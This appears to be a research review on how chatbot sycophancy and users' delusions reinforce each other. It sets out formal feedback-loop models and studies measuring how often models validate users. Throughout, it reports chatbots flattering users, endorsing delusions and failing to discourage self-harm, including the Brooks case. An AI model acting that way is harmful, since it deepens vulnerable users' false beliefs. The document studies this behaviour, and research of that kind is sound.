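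Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, simulated each user by giving a language model five posts by a Reddit user and telling it to reply in that person's style. They then ran 34-turn conversations between the simulated users and GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. Delusion-related language increased over the conversation when the posts came from people active in forums on paranoia, hallucinations or feelings of unreality, but stayed level or declined when they came from people in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering.

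That contrast fits the idea that the user's starting point matters, but the score is biased toward showing it. Shimgekar and colleagues trained the score to tell posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second, so a simulated user who drifts toward the usual topics of his source forum will score higher even if he hasn't become more convinced of anything.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also used simulation, but measured the chatbot's behavior rather than the user's belief. The study tested every combination of five simulated vulnerabilities, six conversational aims and nine chatbots three times, and an automated judge rated how concerning the replies were. The chatbots gave the most concerning replies to users with psychosis or mania, and gave less concerning replies to healthy controls than to vulnerable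 users. The size of this difference depended on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed near the bottom of the scale with every kind of user, Grok 4 was concerning with most of them, and several others, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, varied more with the user. The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so the ratings don't indicate how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

This result exposes a weakness in all the calculations above, which treat π as a property of the chatbot and d as a property of the user. If a chatbot validates people with psychosis more than it validates others, the users with the strongest biases also face the highest π. An average agreement rate across all users would then understate the risk to the most vulnerable.

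### How strong are these biases in real people?

Experiments on delusions rarely produce numbers that can be used in a model of conversation. Scores for the bias against disconfirming evidence come from ratings of how plausible a story seems, not from evidence of known strength, so they can't be converted into d. Researchers can still use them to test whether the bias goes with firmer belief. Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026), in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, tested 75 patients recently hospitalized with psychosis. Of four broad factors, only poor belief updating was associated with how firmly patients held their delusions. It accounted for about 6% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and the association fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

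People who revise their beliefs poorly may still want more evidence. Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024), in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, studied people with varying degrees of psychosis-like traits. Participants interpreted social scenes from blurred pictures and could skip the clearer versions that followed. Those with more of these traits revised their interpretations less but were no less inclined to seek information. In the conversation model, seeking more evidence doesn't help such a user if his d is below the threshold, because each reply makes him more certain on average.

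The weight people give a chatbot's replies is even harder to estimate, and the closest evidence is about advice from other people. Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012), in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, asked 30 patients with schizophrenia and 30 healthy people to date 35 events, such as Marilyn Monroe's death. Participants then saw someone else's answers and could revise their own. Healthy people in such tasks typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice. The patients gave the advice more weight than the healthy participants did, although 28 of the 30 patients had some degree of delusion. *Taking others into account* found instead that patients gave others' opinions too little weight. The review *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* describes another experiment, in which patients relied more on the direction of a person's gaze than on non-social cues.

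These results disagree even on whether patients overweight or underweight what others tell them. They would be compatible if the weight depended on the subject and the source. A person might reject his family's objections to a delusion but readily accept a chatbot's remarks on other subjects, including some that support the delusion. A model with a single d for all contrary evidence could not represent this difference.

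*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites several experiments in which people sometimes gave good news more credence than bad, much like the user who wants the falsehood to be true. The paper's own evidence on sycophantic AI is more reassuring than those experiments would suggest.

Nobody has yet fitted a model of this kind to people with delusions talking to chatbots. The closest attempt is *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which uses real chat logs to estimate how strongly each party influences the other and how long the influence lasts. It does not estimate how much weight the user gives to evidence for and against his belief. To estimate that, researchers would need to know his confidence before and after replies of known strength, some supporting the belief and some opposing it.

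## When does mutual influence become self-sustaining?

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, only the user's belief changes. A real chatbot's position can also grow stronger, because its earlier replies stay in the conversation. To study that, a modeler needs to track both the user's belief and the position the chatbot's text expresses, with a rule for how each affects the other.

### Loop gain

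Suppose a video raises a user's log-odds for a false claim by 1. He writes a more confident message, and the chatbot's position moves by 0.8 in the same direction. The user then takes up half of the chatbot's movement, so 0.4 of the original change comes back to him. This fraction is the loop gain:

loop gain = share the chatbot takes up × share the user takes up

On the next pass, 0.16 comes back, then 0.064, and so on. If the gain is below 1, the original change and all its echoes add up to:

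total change = original change ÷ (1 − loop gain)

Here the total is 1.67, so the conversation increases the video's effect by two-thirds and then adds no more. If the gain is above 1, each round of influence is larger than the last, and the belief keeps growing long after the video has stopped affecting it.

Because the gain is a product, a chatbot that copies the user completely doesn't necessarily cause a runaway. If the user takes up only half of what the chatbot expresses, the gain is 0.5. Timing also matters because, according to *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the influence of delusional messages builds up when new ones arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded, but tends to fade in slower exchanges.

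### The lock-in theorem

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proves a general result about such loops. The paper mainly concerns a population of users and a language model that learns from them, but its equations also apply to a single user and model.

Several agents try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many hours shorter a remedy makes a cold. At each step, every agent does three things.

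1. He makes a private observation, which equals the true value plus random error, and averages it with his earlier ones. The precision of this private estimate grows in proportion to the number of observations.
2. He looks at the current overall belief of each agent he trusts and multiplies its precision by a trust weight. A weight of 0 means that he ignores the other agent, and 1 means that he takes the other's stated precision at face value. Above 1, he gives the other's belief even more weight than that.
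3. He combines these beliefs with his private estimate, weighting each by its precision.

For a user who listens only to a chatbot, the precision of his overall belief is then:

new precision = private precision + trust × chatbot's precision

The user mistakenly treats the chatbot's belief as an independent source, although it already incorporates his own. The chatbot makes the same error with his belief, so both count the same observations repeatedly.

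The trust matrix contains all the trust weights, with a row for each agent who trusts and a column for each agent who is trusted. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which trust multiplies precision at each step. Qiu and colleagues proved that if the spectral radius is below 1, every agent's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, at least one agent has no chance of converging on the truth, however many observations that agent makes.

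Now take one chatbot and N − 1 users who talk only to it. The chatbot gives each user a trust of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot a trust of λ₂. Then:

spectral radius = √((N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂)

The square root appears because a belief takes two steps to reach the chatbot and return. False lock-in therefore occurs if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1. In the simulations, groups for which this product was 0.9 moved toward the truth, while all 15 groups for which it was 1.1 settled on a wrong answer. At exactly 1, the groups still approached the truth but were overconfident.

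With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for mutual influence to sustain itself. This assumes the chatbot adds up the precision of everyone it learns from. If it averaged its users instead, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the number of users would cancel out and the condition would be λ₂ > 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

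For one user and one chatbot, the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, so the product is the loop gain for precision. To meet this condition, at least one party must treat the other's belief as more reliable than the other party indicated. A user who regards the chatbot as an authority might do that, and so might a chatbot that turns a tentative idea into a confident one, as ChatGPT did with Brooks's first remarks about mathematics. In a population, λ₁ represents how strongly training absorbs users' preferences over months. In a single conversation, it would have to represent how closely the chatbot's replies follow the user's messages.

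### Overconfidence before falsehood

A pair below the threshold can still become badly mistaken. The following calculation uses Qiu and colleagues' equations but is not their own. The chatbot has no evidence about the remedy, so it can only repeat what the user has told it.

Suppose the user estimates from his own observations that the remedy shortens a cold by 10 hours, with a standard error of 10 hours. With no other information, he should be 84% sure that it helps at all. If he and the chatbot each trust the other at 0.9, the loop gain is 0.81. His precision is 1.81 times its original value after one pass around the loop and 2.47 times after two. With further passes, the multiplier approaches 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

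| Trust in each direction | Loop gain | Precision multiplied by | Belief that the remedy helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 98.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 99.9% |

The user's best estimate is 10 hours in every row, because the chatbot returns the number he gave it. Only his certainty changes. If the remedy does nothing, he has become almost certain of a falsehood even though the gain never reached 1, so staying below the theorem's threshold does not prevent false certainty in a yes-or-no belief. He can still recover by making more observations. With a gain of 0.81, his private evidence has about a fifth of the total weight, and as that evidence improves, his overall belief returns to the truth.

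### What gets locked in

Above the threshold, the precision of the echo grows exponentially, while private precision grows only linearly with the number of observations. New observations therefore get less and less weight, and the estimate stops moving close to the value set by the early ones.

"False" in the theorem means "not exactly right". By the same equations, if trust is 1.1 in each direction, the user's final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 21 observations, even if he makes thousands. If trust is 2 in each direction, that number falls to three. Just above the threshold, a user may be far too certain of an answer that is roughly correct. The loop preserves an early error without pushing the estimate toward an extreme. This could help explain why a belief persists, but it doesn't explain how a remark about pi led to a belief in a threat to global encryption.

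The lock-in also depends on continued trust. Qiu and colleagues extended the theorem to varying trust, provided that the trust changes slowly and the gain stays above a fixed level greater than 1. The user in their model keeps a separate record of his private observations, so if his trust in the chatbot fell to zero, his next belief would rest on those observations alone. Brooks's belief collapsed in a similar way once he compared ChatGPT's replies with Gemini's. Real people probably don't keep their own observations so separate, and someone who has forgotten which ideas came from the chatbot would find it harder to discard them.

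Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. The instructions probably contributed, because they told each copy to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The copies also received no outside evidence, so the simulation can't show convergence on a falsehood.

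For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages took a downward turn at each of three model updates, although it rose over the year among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. It concerns what a population talks about, and is only weak evidence of how certain any one person becomes.

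### Two stable beliefs

Ghosh and colleagues obtain a threshold in a different way. They follow the user's log-odds for the delusional view, H, and treat the chatbot's reply as an immediate echo of it, so the chatbot has no separate state. Without cited sources, their equation is:

rate of change of H = aH − r₂eᴴ + r₁e⁻ᴴ + r₁ − r₂

As before, the feedback gain, a, is the chatbot's echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the user drifts toward the delusional and the objective view, respectively.

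If the two rates both equal r, the equation is simple near 50% belief:

rate of change of H ≈ (a − 2r) × H

When a is below 2r, the user returns to 50% after any lean. When a is above 2r, 50% becomes unstable and a stable belief appears on each side of it, so the direction of a slight lean determines which belief the user reaches. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity to detect sycophancy. An undecided user could open several separate conversations, lean slightly in a different direction in each, and see whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence.

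They describe the conviction beyond the threshold as "unshakeable". We can check this by using their equation to calculate how strong the stable belief is and how much contrary evidence would remove it. The equation treats outside evidence as a steady push against the delusional view. The last column of the table gives the weakest push that removes the belief, measured by the level to which it would lower the belief of an undecided user who wasn't talking to a chatbot. Here r is 0.5, so the threshold is a gain of 1.

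| Gain, a | Stable belief in the delusional view | Evidence that dislodges it would lower an undecided person to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | Not applicable |
| 1.1 | 68% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 42% |
| 2 | 90% | 31% |
| 5 | 97% | 7% |
| 10.8 | 99% | 2% |

At gains of 1.5 and 2, typical of the published examples, the user is fairly confident, but moderate evidence can change his mind if it lasts long enough. Once his belief falls below 50%, the chatbot starts echoing the objective view, so he stays on that side even if the evidence stops. A conviction of 99% requires a gain almost eleven times the threshold. "Unshakeable" is therefore too strong for most of the range of gains Ghosh and colleagues explore.

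Conviction stays moderate because the feedback grows in proportion to H, while the user's pull back toward doubt grows exponentially. The pull grows this way because the model assumes he loses a fixed share of his confidence in each unit of time, and near certainty, losing even one percentage point is a large change in log-odds. Someone whose doubts fade as he becomes more certain would have a much firmer delusion at the same gain. We can't determine from the model which kind of person is more realistic.

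The sudden split also requires a perfectly balanced user. If r₁ is 0.6 and r₂ is 0.4, the user's belief rises smoothly from 60% without a chatbot to 68% at a gain of 0.5 and 82% at a gain of 1. Above a threshold gain of about 1.7, a stable objective belief also appears, and he could settle there if he began as a skeptic. A factual sycophant raises the effective gain for either user, because the facts it selects push him in the direction he already leans.

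### Counting an echo as a second opinion

In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) describe people who fail to allow for repetition in the information they receive, which they call persuasion bias. One consequence is that a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

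However, repetition doesn't always make opinions more extreme. In the DeGroot model, a standard model of group opinion, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and a chatbot's replies express 50%. The user gives the chatbot a weight of 0.3 and himself 0.7, while the chatbot gives the user 0.6 and itself 0.4. They end up agreeing on 70%, which leaves the user less certain than when he began. Neither opinion can rise above 80%, because an average can't lie outside the opinions that went into it.

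In a variant called the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each party also keeps giving some weight to its initial opinion, which makes any later disturbance die out. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted this variant to groups of language models discussing a fictional person. Across five models, the average weight on the initial opinion ranged from 2% to 18%, so initial opinions had little lasting influence. Each model was talking to copies of itself, so the figures may not apply to a chat with a person.

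Opinions can become extreme when people add up what they hear instead of averaging it. *A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* (Bouttier, Leclercq et al., 2024) extends circular inference from a single brain to people who exchange messages. In the simplest version, everyone broadcasts their full belief, and each listener adds the messages to their own evidence. When two people do this, each gets their own contribution back from the other and counts it again.

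Bouttier and colleagues doubt that people talk like this, since we usually tell friends things they don't already know. But a chatbot often does restate the user's idea. If the trust parameter in their message equation is 0.9 in each direction and the chatbot has no evidence, a user whose own evidence justifies 60% belief ends up at about 84%. Near 50% belief, the loop multiplies log-odds by 5.3, as in the model of Qiu and colleagues. It amplifies stronger beliefs less because the trust parameter caps the strength of each message.

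The remedy is for each speaker to subtract what the listener previously told him. This works perfectly for one user and one chatbot, where the user stays at 60%, but it fails in a larger network because a person's opinion can return to him through a third person. Bouttier and colleagues simulated a network of 200 people who subtracted only direct echoes. Although these people received weak, random evidence that favored neither answer, most became at least 99% confident. Sometimes everyone agreed, and sometimes the network split into opposing clusters. A further correction, adjusted to the loops around each person, kept their beliefs close to uncertainty. A user who asks a friend for a second opinion should therefore find out whether the friend has asked the same chatbot.

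Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, found that echo chambers can emerge even among Bayesian agents who make no errors. Broadcasting truthful information to everyone reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Two agents that predict each other

In all the models so far, one party's belief directly enters the other's calculation. Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, instead use active inference, a version of predictive processing in which an agent reduces prediction error by acting as well as by revising its beliefs. For example, an agent that expects to sing a note can make the prediction come true by singing it.

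The two agents are simulated songbirds with the same internal model of birdsong. They take turns, each singing for two seconds while the other listens. When listening, a bird gives sound a high precision, so prediction errors change its expectations. When singing, it lowers that precision, because otherwise the slight delay in hearing itself would disrupt the song. Birds that can't hear each other follow unrelated patterns. Once they can, their internal states match almost immediately, and each can take up the song where the other stopped.

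A companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, adds learning. The parameter that controls the richness of each bird's song starts at 0.5 for one bird and 1 for the other. Over 32 exchanges, the two values converge and both birds sing a fairly rich song. If they can't hear each other, both songs, even the better singer's, become simpler and disappear by about the sixteenth exchange. The exchange therefore sustains a pattern that neither bird would maintain alone.

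These simulations show that agreement can arise merely because two agents are trying to predict each other. They don't show that the agreement would be false, since the birds have nothing outside the song to be right or wrong about. The simulations also have no threshold of trust that the agents must reach. The relative precision of their beliefs affects which agent changes more. Friston and Frith expect a listener with imprecise beliefs to move a long way toward a knowledgeable speaker, who moves only a little. The comparison with a chatbot is loose because the birds' learning changes their internal parameters, while a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed during a chat and only its input text changes.

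### Why the thresholds disagree

The models give different answers even for the simplest case of one user and one chatbot.

| Model | When influence sustains itself | What then happens |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | λ₁λ₂ is above 1 | Certainty grows without limit and the estimate freezes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | a is above 2r, for a balanced user | Belief settles at a level that depends on a |
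| DeGroot averaging | No threshold | The two agree on a view between their starting points |
| Bouttier and colleagues, full broadcasting | Never for a pair without evidence | The user is overconfident, but only within limits |
| Friston and Frith | The agents can hear each other and share a model | Their expectations match |

Qiu's and Ghosh's thresholds differ largely because their models treat earlier replies differently. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the user combines his private evidence with only the chatbot's latest belief at each step, so a belief the chatbot echoes grows only if it comes back stronger than he expressed it. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, each echo adds to what the user already believes, so the belief grows as long as the echoes add more than he forgets. If he forgot nothing, even the faintest echo would eventually lead to runaway belief.

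Suppose a user is 60% sure of a false claim, and the chatbot echoes 20% of his current log-odds back to him each round. If each echo replaces the previous one, his confidence settles at 62%. If he adds every echo to his total and forgets nothing, his confidence passes 99% after 14 rounds. If he adds every echo but loses 30% of his log-odds per round, his confidence drifts back toward 50%.

It makes sense for a user to replace the old reply with the new one when the chatbot is restating its position, and to add the new reply to the old when it reports something new. A user with persuasion bias treats restatements as new, and someone who asks for reassurance 50 times, as Brooks did, could make that mistake each time. Researchers who estimate influence from chat logs therefore need to know how long each reply's effect lasts as well as how strong it is, because a loop gain of 0.2 per exchange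 is harmless for a user who replaces old replies but enough for a runaway in one who adds them up.

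## How does the chatbot's side of the loop behave?

The formal models need three numbers for the chatbot: how often it validates the user, how far its stated position moves when the user expresses a view, and how long it keeps a position it has stated. Researchers have measured something close to each of these, though rarely in the same test, and they define agreement in several ways.

### How often do chatbots agree?

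The largest sample of ordinary use comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 from different users, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, 9% of the guidance conversations included sycophantic behavior, but the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, a common theme of delusions. After Anthropic added training data on guidance, Claude Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6.

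*FIGS* (2026) covers newer models and scores multi-turn conversations against a set of rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash received the worst sycophancy score in 81 of 390 test cases (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 50 (13%), and GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 12 each (3%). Every model broke the rule about resisting pressure more often than any other sycophancy rule. Grok 4.6 broke it in 54 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 178.

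Another common method is to test whether a model gives up its answer to a factual question when the user suggests a different one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user suggested the right one, so some of these changes were improvements.

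In *DelusionEval*, the test closest to Brooks's situation, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the real chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, asked for the next reply, and had another model check it for one of 16 behaviors. Sycophancy ranged from 9.9% of replies for Qwen3.5-9B to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 62.2% in the original chats. The rate of delusional replies, such as those endorsing the user's delusion, varied more, from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70% for Grok 4.20. Although Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest sycophancy rate, it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

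| Test | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any sycophantic behavior in a guidance conversation | 9% overall, 38% on spirituality |
| *FIGS* | The worst sycophancy score | 3% for GPT-6 Astra, 21% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Shapira and colleagues | Adopting the user's answer, right or wrong | 21% for Opus 5, 78% for Sonnet 5 |
| Moore and colleagues | A sycophantic reply to a user who spiraled | 10% for Qwen3.5-9B, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

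### Why is a benchmark score not π?

In Chandra and colleagues' model, π is the share of replies that the chatbot chooses in order to validate the user, whereas a benchmark counts replies that agree with the user for any reason. The 50% to 70% estimate they cite comes from testing how models respond when users challenge their answers. But Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating reasonably. A model may also answer differently merely because someone asked again, so *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs each test conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line.

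Reported rates of sycophancy also depend on how researchers count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a rate of 32.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but it counts a question if at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the model's answer. If each question were tested with three wrong opinions that acted independently, a chance of about 12% per opinion would produce that figure.

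Anthropic's 9% is a share of conversations, and very different patterns of sycophancy could produce it. If each conversation had ten replies and sycophantic replies were spread evenly across conversations, one sycophantic reply in a hundred would be enough to produce the 9%. An undecided naive user's risk of a catastrophic spiral would then be barely above the 0.8% risk with an impartial chatbot. If instead the chatbot always agreed in 9% of conversations and was impartial in the rest, the average risk would be about 5%.

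The same model can behave differently in a benchmark and in a product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran half through the API, the programming interface that most benchmarks use, and half through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and other negative behavior through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the difference was smaller. When they tested the same API model two months apart, its behavior reversed.

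A researcher could estimate π more directly by asking a chatbot the same question as a believer and as a skeptic. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a sycophant that can invent results supports a false claim with probability 0.4 × (1 − π) + π when the user voices it and 0.4 × (1 − π) when he denies it. The difference is π, so a chatbot that supported the believer in 70% of replies and the skeptic in 20% would have a π of 0.5. Subtracting the two rates removes any support the chatbot would have given anyway. The estimate would apply only to that subject and kind of user, since sycophancy varies with both.

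### What moves the chatbot's position?

A language model can adapt to the text in front of it without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. One way to understand this is as Bayesian updating about what kind of text the model is continuing:

chance of a reply = sum over kinds of conversation of (chance of the reply in that kind × probability of that kind so far)

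Suppose a model's predictions initially give 90% weight to a conversation with a careful tutor and 10% to one in which two enthusiasts develop a theory together. If each exchange of praise is twice as likely between the enthusiasts as with the tutor, five exchanges raise the weight on the enthusiasts to 78%. The chatbot's own compliments count too, so an early compliment makes later ones more likely. On this reading, a model can correctly predict how such a conversation would continue even if the theory is false, because it treats praise as evidence of which kind of conversation it is in, not of whether the theory is true.

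This is an idealization. Shapira and colleagues note that language models often depart from Bayes' rule, and they use the rule only as a standard for judging whether an update is justified.

Atwell and colleagues measured such departures for claims about the world, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. The earlier answers determine what the last one should be. For example, a model that starts at 50% and rates the evidence 1.5 times as likely with the outcome as without it should answer 60%, so an answer of 70% is an over-update. They then repeated the last question, adding either that a named person believed in the outcome or that the user did.

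GPT-4o-mini's log-odds for an outcome rose by 0.40 when the user believed in it, about as much as one supporting reply adds in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. But they rose by 0.32 when someone else believed in it, so only 0.08 was specific to the user. Claude Haiku 4.5's log-odds rose by 0.15, and slightly less than half of that was specific to the user. Those of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, rose by 1.16 when the user believed in the outcome and hardly at all when a third party did. Starting from 50%, the shifts toward the user's belief would take GPT-4o-mini to 60%, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 54% and Llama 3.2 1B to 76%.

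The user's opinion generally increased a model's error when the model had already over-updated on the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had under-updated. The increase follows almost automatically, because pushing an estimate that is already too high further in the user's direction must make it worse. Over all cases, the average error changed by between −0.03 and +0.06 on the probability scale, depending on the model, so a model that moves toward the user doesn't necessarily reason worse overall.

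To test whether the user has special influence, Shapira and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested adopted it more often from a credible external source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Without supporting evidence, however, the user had more influence than a neutral third party.

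The models followed the user about equally often when the instructions said that only a private grader would see the answer, so they don't seem to agree only when there is a user to please. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is largely ordinary in-context updating that gives a bare assertion too much weight. Training on human ratings could still cause sycophancy, because it could have produced this excess weight.

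### Can developers remove sycophancy by itself?

If sycophancy is part of a useful ability, removing it may damage that ability. Shapira and colleagues tested this in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They identified 1,000 weights that supported giving in to the user and set them to zero. The models gave in less often and performed about as well as before on reading, factual and coding tests. But they accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, including correct ones.

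The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. The two abilities therefore share only some components, and better training might separate them.

The same trade-off appears between whole models. Opus 5 accepted a reliable source's answer in 27% of cases and the user's in 21%, while Sonnet 5 accepted them in 98% and 78%. Opus 5 seems much less sycophantic, but largely because it rarely changes its answer for anyone. Instructions against sycophancy also tended to lower both rates. This resistance to changing answers is a drawback in a delusional spiral, because the user may need the chatbot to respond to outside evidence. Brooks, for example, pasted Gemini's criticism into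 his ChatGPT conversation.

A remedy can also improve a sycophancy score without making the model much more independent. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, and the shift specific to the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift toward third parties' opinions rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model still moved a total of 0.78 toward a user's opinion.

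Instructions to be factual can also make a chatbot worse at validating users when validation is appropriate. In *FIGS*, a factual prompt lowered every model's rate of sycophancy failures, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but raised every model's failure rate in cases that tested appropriate validation. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

The trade-off Shapira and colleagues describe concerns factual answers. They found no consistent evidence that the same components support excessive praise for a user's work or validation of his personal judgments. Much of what ChatGPT told Brooks was praise, so reducing that praise may require a separate remedy, and this remedy might not make the model less open to correction.

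### What happens in conversations with simulated users?

To see how a chatbot's position develops over several turns, researchers usually have a second language model play the user. In the 300 conversations that Dohnány and colleagues simulated, the coefficients for paranoia were 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, which multiply to a loop gain of about 0.17. If each party responded only to the other's last message, any rise in paranoia would quickly die out. But each party's paranoia also carries over from its own previous message. A rise keeps growing if:

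(1 − share carried over)² < loop gain

This assumes that both parties carry over the same share. With a gain of 0.17, the loop runs away only if that share is above about 59%, so the two published coefficients aren't enough to determine whether it does.

Dohnány and colleagues also assigned the chatbot a persona, to represent habits it might develop over a much longer conversation. The study therefore shows how a chatbot that already has such a habit responds from turn to turn, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would develop the habit or how long that would take.

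Shimgekar and colleagues simulated conversations between Reddit users and chatbots, scoring delusion-related language from 0 to 1. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for users from forums on paranoia and similar experiences, and fell by 0.013 per turn for the comparison users. The two smaller models gave similar results.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used a system called SIM-VAIL to run 810 conversations between simulated users and nine chatbots. Ratings of concerning chatbot behavior also rose over time, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed at low risk, some escalated gradually, some escalated after the first turn, and some escalated and then recovered. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so part of the average rise may reflect their growing pressure rather than a change in the chatbot. Ratings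 of single replies were noisy. The automated judge's ratings correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, and the clinicians' ratings correlated with one another at 0.41.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a delusion by running two matched versions of each conversation. The user's distress increased in the same way in both, but he had a delusion in only one. The researchers created 30 fictional users from features of 40 reported cases and ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 validated delusional content in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models.

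When Aquilina and colleagues asked the chatbots to assess the user's distress, the chatbots recognized it about equally well whether or not the user was also delusional. But some of them acted on it much less often when the user was delusional. When users spoke of harming themselves or others, OLMo-3-7B directed them toward help in 37.2% of replies when they were only distressed and in 8.3% when they also had a delusion.

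A language model that plays a patient writes plausible messages for the person it has been told to imitate, but it has no beliefs for the chatbot to change. It may accept reassurance, or build on a delusional reply, more readily than a real person would. It also doesn't lose sleep or talk to friends, as a real person might. The conversations in these studies lasted at most 50 turns, while Brooks's lasted 300 hours. The studies are good evidence of how chatbots respond to delusional text, but they estimate a chatbot's influence on another language model rather than on a person.

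Moore and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it uses real users' messages. But those users can't respond to the chatbot's new reply, so each test covers only one step of the loop.

### Does the chatbot keep its position?

Moore and colleagues tested longer histories by adding earlier messages from the same chats. With 350 more messages, replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after controlling for the amount of delusional content in the chatbot's earlier replies. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero.

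If other language models behave the same way, a long conversation changes the position the chatbot expresses more than it changes how often the chatbot flatters. A model of the loop with a fixed π would not capture the change in position, which is a reason to track that position separately.

Aquilina and colleagues found that in conversations with a delusional user, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer suggestions to seek help (−0.44). When the user had no delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). They suggest that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the chatbot to intervene later. The negative correlation might partly reflect differences between chatbots, since those that accept delusional premises may also be less likely to suggest help at any point.

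Weilnhammer and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the conversation history. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, then continued the original and edited versions with the same chatbot. Over the next five turns, replies in the edited version were on average 0.41 points less concerning on a ten-point scale, and the difference did not shrink detectably. The simulated user also read the edited reply, so part of the effect may have come through the user's messages. Researchers can also estimate a chatbot's influence on itself from real chat logs.

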